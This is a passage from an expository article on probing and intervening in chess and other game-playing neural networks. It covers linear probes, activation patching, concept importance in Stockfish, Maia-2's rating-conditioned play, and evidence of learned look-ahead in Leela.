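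One could also pass the activations of earlier layers to the value head, as the researchers did with the policy head. The value head was trained only on the final layer's activations, so a poor result from an earlier layer might reflect a different format rather than missing information. Judging a good result would require a stricter count than the one for forgotten puzzles. A chess position often has 30 or more legal moves, so a layer seldom finds the only good one by chance. Hex has only two verdicts, so whenever the final one is wrong, any layer that disagrees with it is right. With 15 layers to choose from, almost every error could look like a forgotten win or loss. The researcher would have to choose the layer in advance and count the correct verdicts it reverses as well as the errors it corrects.

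## Whether and how the network uses what a probe finds

Even when a probe reads the exact value from a hidden layer more accurately than the network itself estimates it, the later layers may not use this information. If they do, the probe still doesn't show whether the earlier layers produced it by memorising the position, applying a rule of thumb or looking ahead.

### Removing or shifting the decoded value

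A linear probe for a numerical label computes w · h + b. Moving the activations h along the direction of w changes the decoded value, and moving them at right angles to w does not. Write ‖w‖ for the length of w and u = w / ‖w‖ for the same direction with length 1. A researcher can then change the activations in one layer and let the rest of the network run as usual:

removal: h′ = h − (u · h) u

shift: h′ = h + α u

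Removal gives every position the same decoded value, b. A shift changes the decoded value by α‖w‖.

For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, h = (2, 1), and a probe has w = (0.3, 0.4) and b = 0. The decoded value is 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, a win. The length of w is 0.5, so the unit vector along it is u = (0.6, 0.8). Removing the component of h along u gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6), which decodes to 0. Shifting h by αu with α = −4 instead gives h′ = (−0.4, −2.2), which decodes to −1, a loss. A probe with separate scores for win, draw and loss has two directions to remove, because its probabilities depend only on the differences between the three scores.

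If the value head uses the decoded value, removing that value from the network's activations should bring the head's estimates for won and drawn positions closer together, and shifting the activations towards a win should raise its estimate. Both effects should be larger than those of equally large changes in random directions.

Testing whether the value affects the choice of move takes more care. The value describes the whole position, so making a position look won doesn't by itself favor one move over another in the policy head. A program that compares the positions after each move also won't change its choice if the researcher shifts all their values equally.

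The researcher should therefore shift only one of them. In the king-and-pawn example, after White plays king to d5, Black draws only with king to d7. Suppose a program chooses Black's move by comparing value estimates one move ahead. If the researcher shifts the position after king to d7 from a draw to a win for White, the program should stop preferring that move. If the researcher instead removes the direction from all the positions, the program should find it harder to tell the drawing move from the losing ones.

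The exact-value probe usually agrees with the verdict probe, which predicts the network's own judgement, so their directions probably overlap. A shift along the exact-value probe's direction, w, can then change the value head's output just by changing the network's ordinary estimate. Subtracting the overlap avoids this. If e is the verdict probe's direction with length 1, a shift along w − (w · e) e changes the exact-value probe's output but not the verdict probe's. If the value head still responds more to this shift than to random ones, the later layers probably use something beyond the estimate that the verdict probe finds.

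### How these tests can mislead

Removing the direction a probe finds may have no effect even though the network uses the game value. Suppose two groups of activations both encode the value, and a later layer uses whichever is larger. A probe with a penalty on its weights may read only one group, so removing the probe's direction leaves the other group intact.

The later layers can also restore what the researcher removed. Pálsson and Björnsson's *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* cites 2021 work by Elazar and colleagues that observed this. One remedy is to train a new probe after each removal and remove its direction too, until no probe does better than the floor.

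A network may retain a position's value in a form that a linear probe can't read. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and reconstruct it from them. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became worse at detecting whether White had a queen, although the network could reconstruct the board almost perfectly.

The opposite error is also possible, because removing a probe's direction can change the output by damaging something else. In the pawn ending, a probe for the exact value may rely partly on activations that encode how far the pawn has advanced. Removing its direction would then distort that information, and the value head's output might change as a result. According to Pálsson and Björnsson, Kumar and colleagues found in 2022 that probe-guided removal can destroy other features that a network needs while leaving part of the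 target behind.

The researcher can check for such damage by testing probes for the pawn's rank and the kings' squares before and after the removal. If the probes become much less accurate, a change in the value estimate is weak evidence that the network uses the exact value. Each additional direction removed to eliminate hidden copies makes such damage more likely.

A large shift can also create activations that the network would never produce itself. Activation patching reduces this problem by copying activations from another real position. A tablebase can supply pairs of positions that differ by one king step and have different exact values. Pairs with an equally small difference and the same value can serve as controls.

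### Probe accuracy and importance

In 2024, Pálsson and Björnsson compared how well probes detect six concepts in Stockfish's evaluation network with how much each concept matters in play. For each concept, they trained a network on data that excluded positions containing it. This network then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the data, and they used the rating difference to measure the concept's importance.

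| Concept left out of training | Rating loss |
|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one player has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one player has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one player has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Probes on the full network detected the bishop pair and the knight pair about equally well, but a network that had never seen the bishop pair lost twice as many rating points as one that had never seen the knight pair. Across the six concepts, the correlation between probe accuracy and importance was 0.69 for linear probes and 0.73 for neural-network probes. These correlations rose to 0.83 and 0.92 when the researchers instead measured how much less accurate a probe was on the network that had never seen the concept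 than on the full network. Subtracting a probe's accuracy on an untrained network did not improve the correlations.

With only six concepts, a measured correlation of 0.69 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.96. The contrast between bishops and knights is stronger evidence because it is based on thousands of games.

Leaving positions out of training is also different from removing information from a trained network. The network trained without the knight-pair positions overvalued the second knight, so it had learned a wrong value for the concept instead of lacking it. The method also can't be applied to exact values, because every position has one. A researcher could leave out a whole ending, but the network would then lack everything else about that ending too.

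### The same information, different moves

Maia-2 is a transformer that predicts the moves of human chess players. Its inputs are the position and the players' rating categories, which comprise 11 bands from below 1100 to 2000 and above. It uses the same weights for every category. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used this in *Playing Dumb* to ask whether the network encodes less about a position when it imitates a weaker player.

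Researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. They trained linear probes for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces and control of squares. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy after each of the network's two transformer blocks. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by only about 0.6 percentage points across the rating settings, and probes trained at one setting also worked at the others.

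Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the policy head, separately for each of 71 concepts. On new positions, the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Heads trained only on activations from the highest rating setting still reached 80.0% at ratings below 1200. The activations at low rating settings therefore contain enough information to choose much better moves.

But a retrained policy head is a kind of probe that predicts the best move. Its success shows that the information is available, which doesn't establish that the original network uses it. The steering experiment tests this more directly by keeping the original policy head and amplifying internal features associated with each concept. Amplifying these features raised the share of best moves to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. The accuracy of the concept probes changed by less than one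 percentage point on average. So activations linked to these concepts can affect the move, but a probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how strongly they do so at a given setting.

The labels in this study describe the current board and don't require looking ahead. Maia-2 could encode threats equally well at every setting but calculate fewer moves ahead at the lower ones, and these probes would miss the difference. Probing for the exact values of endgame positions, which don't depend on the players' ratings, would test this. If a probe trained at the highest setting still found the exact value at the lowest, the network would be choosing worse moves despite encoding that value. If the probe's accuracy fell, the lower setting might have changed the calculation itself, or only how the layer encodes the result.

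### Recall, rules of thumb and look-ahead

A network can reach a position's exact value by different methods. In the king-and-pawn example with Black to move, it could have memorised that the position is a win for White. It could apply the rule that White wins if the white king stands in front of its pawn and has the opposition. Or it could work through Black's replies until the pawn promotes.

Memorising positions and looking ahead lead to different errors. Suppose a network has memorised 80% of the won positions at every distance to mate and guesses between a win and a draw in the rest. It is then wrong in 10% of won positions at every distance. A network that looks exactly five half-moves ahead, and guesses if it finds no mate, makes no errors when mate is at most five half-moves away and is wrong half the time at greater distances.

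| Method | Errors by distance to mate | Where errors cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Level, if the network has memorised the same share at every distance | Positions rare in training |
| Rules of thumb | No fixed pattern | Exceptions to the rules, such as pawns on the a- and h-files |
| Look-ahead | Few up to some distance, then a sharp rise | Positions decided beyond that distance |

Real networks may not show such clean patterns. If some distances are rare in training, as Haque and colleagues suggested for Leela, recall can also produce an error rate that changes with distance. Look-ahead could go deeper in forced lines than in quiet positions, which would make the sharp rise gradual. A network can also combine all three methods.

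### Networks whose method is known

The networks in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* use some of these methods. Language models wrote all the networks' weights directly, without training, so their method is known. One pair of networks plays king and rook against king, and king and queen against king, by rules of thumb. The rules put immediate checkmate first, then avoiding stalemate and bringing the pieces closer to the black king.

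A separate attempt at the same task produced two versions for each ending, one with rules and one that reads the distance to mate from a stored table. The table versions rely on units that each recognise a single position. A position is a list x of 192 zeros and ones, 64 for each of the three pieces, with a one for the square where the piece stands. For a stored position s, the unit computes

max(0, x · (2s − 1) + 189 − 191)

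2s − 1 turns the zeros of s into −1, and 189 is the number of those zeros. If all three pieces match, the result is 3 + 189 − 191 = 1. If one piece stands elsewhere, the result is 1 + 189 − 191 = −1, which the unit turns into 0.

| Result | King and rook | King and queen |
|---|---|---|
| Legal positions with White to move | 175,168 | 144,508 |
| Rules: gives mate when mate in one is possible | 84.9% | 100% |
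| Rules: chosen move shortens the distance to mate | 6.99% | 39.06% |
| Rules: wins a complete game | 0.57% | 9.13% |
| Separate attempt, rules: forces mate against every defence | 8.66% | 29.16% |
| Separate attempt, table: forces mate against every defence | 100% | 100% |

There were 3,000 complete games per ending, against an opponent that always chose the reply that was worst for the network. The table versions needed at most 16 moves to mate with the rook and 10 with the queen, which are the true maximums with perfect play.

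White can win all of these positions, so they share the same win-draw-loss label and we can compare the methods only by distance to mate. The networks with rules do much better at mate in one than at greater distances. Without the mate-in-one positions, about 6.3% of moves shorten the mate with the rook and 38.0% with the queen. The rook result is close to chance, because White has at most 22 legal moves and at least one of them always shortens the mate, so random moves would do so at least 4.5% of the time.

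This drop resembles the one expected from a one-move look-ahead, although the networks have no search procedure. The queen network checks for mate by computing which squares the black king could reach after each candidate move. One could call this either a rule for recognising checkmate or a one-move look-ahead. An error curve can show how far ahead a network's calculations reach, but not which description is better.

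The queen network also shows that a network can play only correct moves and still rarely win. It never gave stalemate or lost its queen in any of the 144,508 positions, so every move kept the win and none was a mistake by the definition used for Leela. But it won fewer than a tenth of its games, because it usually reached the move limit without giving mate.

A linear probe trained on the position-recognising units of the table versions would fail to generalise, even though these networks contain every distance and play perfectly. Each position activates its own unit, so the probe could fit the distances of all its training positions perfectly, but a new position would activate only a unit that was inactive for every training position. The layer that reads out the distances would not have this problem, so a researcher has to probe several layers before concluding that the information is missing.

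A network can also combine rules with recall. In a small version of Connect Four (four columns, five rows, three in a row to win), rules alone gave an optimal move in 99.28% of the 104,399 unfinished positions. The network stores the other 751 as exceptions, so it achieves the exact value from every position, and no test of its moves could distinguish it from a solver.

### Look-ahead in Leela

Leela's method is not known in advance, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reported in 2024 that its policy network uses information about later moves. The researchers used the network without tree search, so any look-ahead had to take place inside it. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the third move is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply.

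The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly changed version in which Leela no longer rated the original solution highly. Leela's network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they used activation patching to copy the activations for a single square from the changed puzzle into the original.

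The researchers measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. In layer 10, patching the square where the piece lands on the third move lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the square the researchers had changed, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

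One attention head in layer 12 often carries this information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Cutting the head's connection between those two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles and had a much larger effect than cutting its other 4,095 connections together.

Other attention heads follow the way particular pieces move. In puzzles with more than three moves, the researchers blocked information from the third move's landing square in the heads that matched the moving piece. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. A probe also identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

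The evidence that Leela uses information about a later move is strong, because the probe and the interventions point to the same squares. But the puzzles are atypical positions. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original collection. The results were weaker for the remaining puzzles.

Patching the opponent's reply in Leela had little effect. This matters for exact values because the negamax rule depends on the opponent's best reply. The reply may have been too obvious to need much calculation, or Leela may recognise a promising follow-up without checking the alternatives.

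### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a clear effect in some groups of puzzles and almost none in others. A probe for the seventh move's landing square had low accuracy, though better than on a random network, so seven moves may be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. The same attention head in layer 12 helped carry information back from later moves, mainly in puzzles that end in checkmate, while a different head was more important in the other puzzles.

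Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two good first moves roughly equal probabilities. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This suggests that the network compares two continuations, which the 2024 study had not tested. But Cruz again found no clear direct effect from the opponent's replies when they landed on separate squares. Cruz also says the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

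A sparse decomposition describes a network's calculations as many small features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to Leela's BT4 network. In the paper's main example, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. The network assigns this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it assigns to a pawn capture.

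| Change to the network or the board | Probability of checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the bishop's contribution to three features on h7 | 23.4% |
| Push the three features strongly in the opposite direction | 0.7% |
| Mark h7 as guarded by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature that marks White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove the pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% |

The small effect of cutting the bishop's contribution is consistent with hidden copies, since features in several layers carry similar information. The drop to 0.7% shows that the features can affect the move, but it exaggerates how much the network normally depends on them. The researchers used a factor of −2, which in this method reverses a feature, whereas a factor of −1 would have removed it.

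The pawn on g2 doesn't affect the checkmate, so looking one move ahead would settle the position with or without it. The network instead seems to weigh the attack against general signs of danger to its own king, much like competing rules of thumb. This is only one position, but it shows that a network with some look-ahead doesn't use it everywhere.

Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. Shared features made up an average of 7.05% of all features in either set, compared with 0.17% for random sets. The network evaluates different moves largely with separate features. This is consistent with the network comparing several lines of play, but also with it applying separate rules to separate moves.

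### Repeating the look-ahead tests with exact labels

Exact labels would add little certainty about which move solves a puzzle, because that is seldom in doubt, but they would help more with choosing the positions. The 2024 study used a weaker network to find changes to a position that affected Leela strongly and the weaker network only slightly. With a tablebase, the researcher can choose changes by whether they alter the position's exact value, without relying on any network's evaluation.

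For each distance to mate, one could select positions with only one winning move and pair each with two near copies, one where the same move still wins and one where it only draws because of a detail that matters several moves later. A rule based on how the first few moves look would treat all three positions alike, while deep enough look-ahead would distinguish the drawn one. If Leela's success dropped sharply beyond a certain distance, and patching the squares of later moves stopped having an effect at about the same distance, look-ahead would be the better explanation.

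With the same positions, a researcher could test whether the network uses look-ahead to evaluate a position or only to rank its moves. The 2024 study and Cruz measured how patching changes the choice of move. A researcher could also record whether patching a later move's square makes the value head's estimate fall from a win towards a draw.

One feature in Lin and colleagues' decomposition is active mainly in positions that the network rates above 0.8. Where the tablebase shows that the network's estimate is wrong, this feature should still follow the estimate. If another feature followed the exact value instead, a researcher could amplify it and see whether the estimate improved.

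These tests would need new measurements at every stage, because the look-ahead evidence comes from puzzles with many pieces and frequent sacrifices. Endings with up to seven pieces have fewer sacrifices, and the attention heads that matter in the puzzles may have little effect there. Recall is also more plausible in small endings, since Leela's developers used tablebases to correct many of the game results in its training data.
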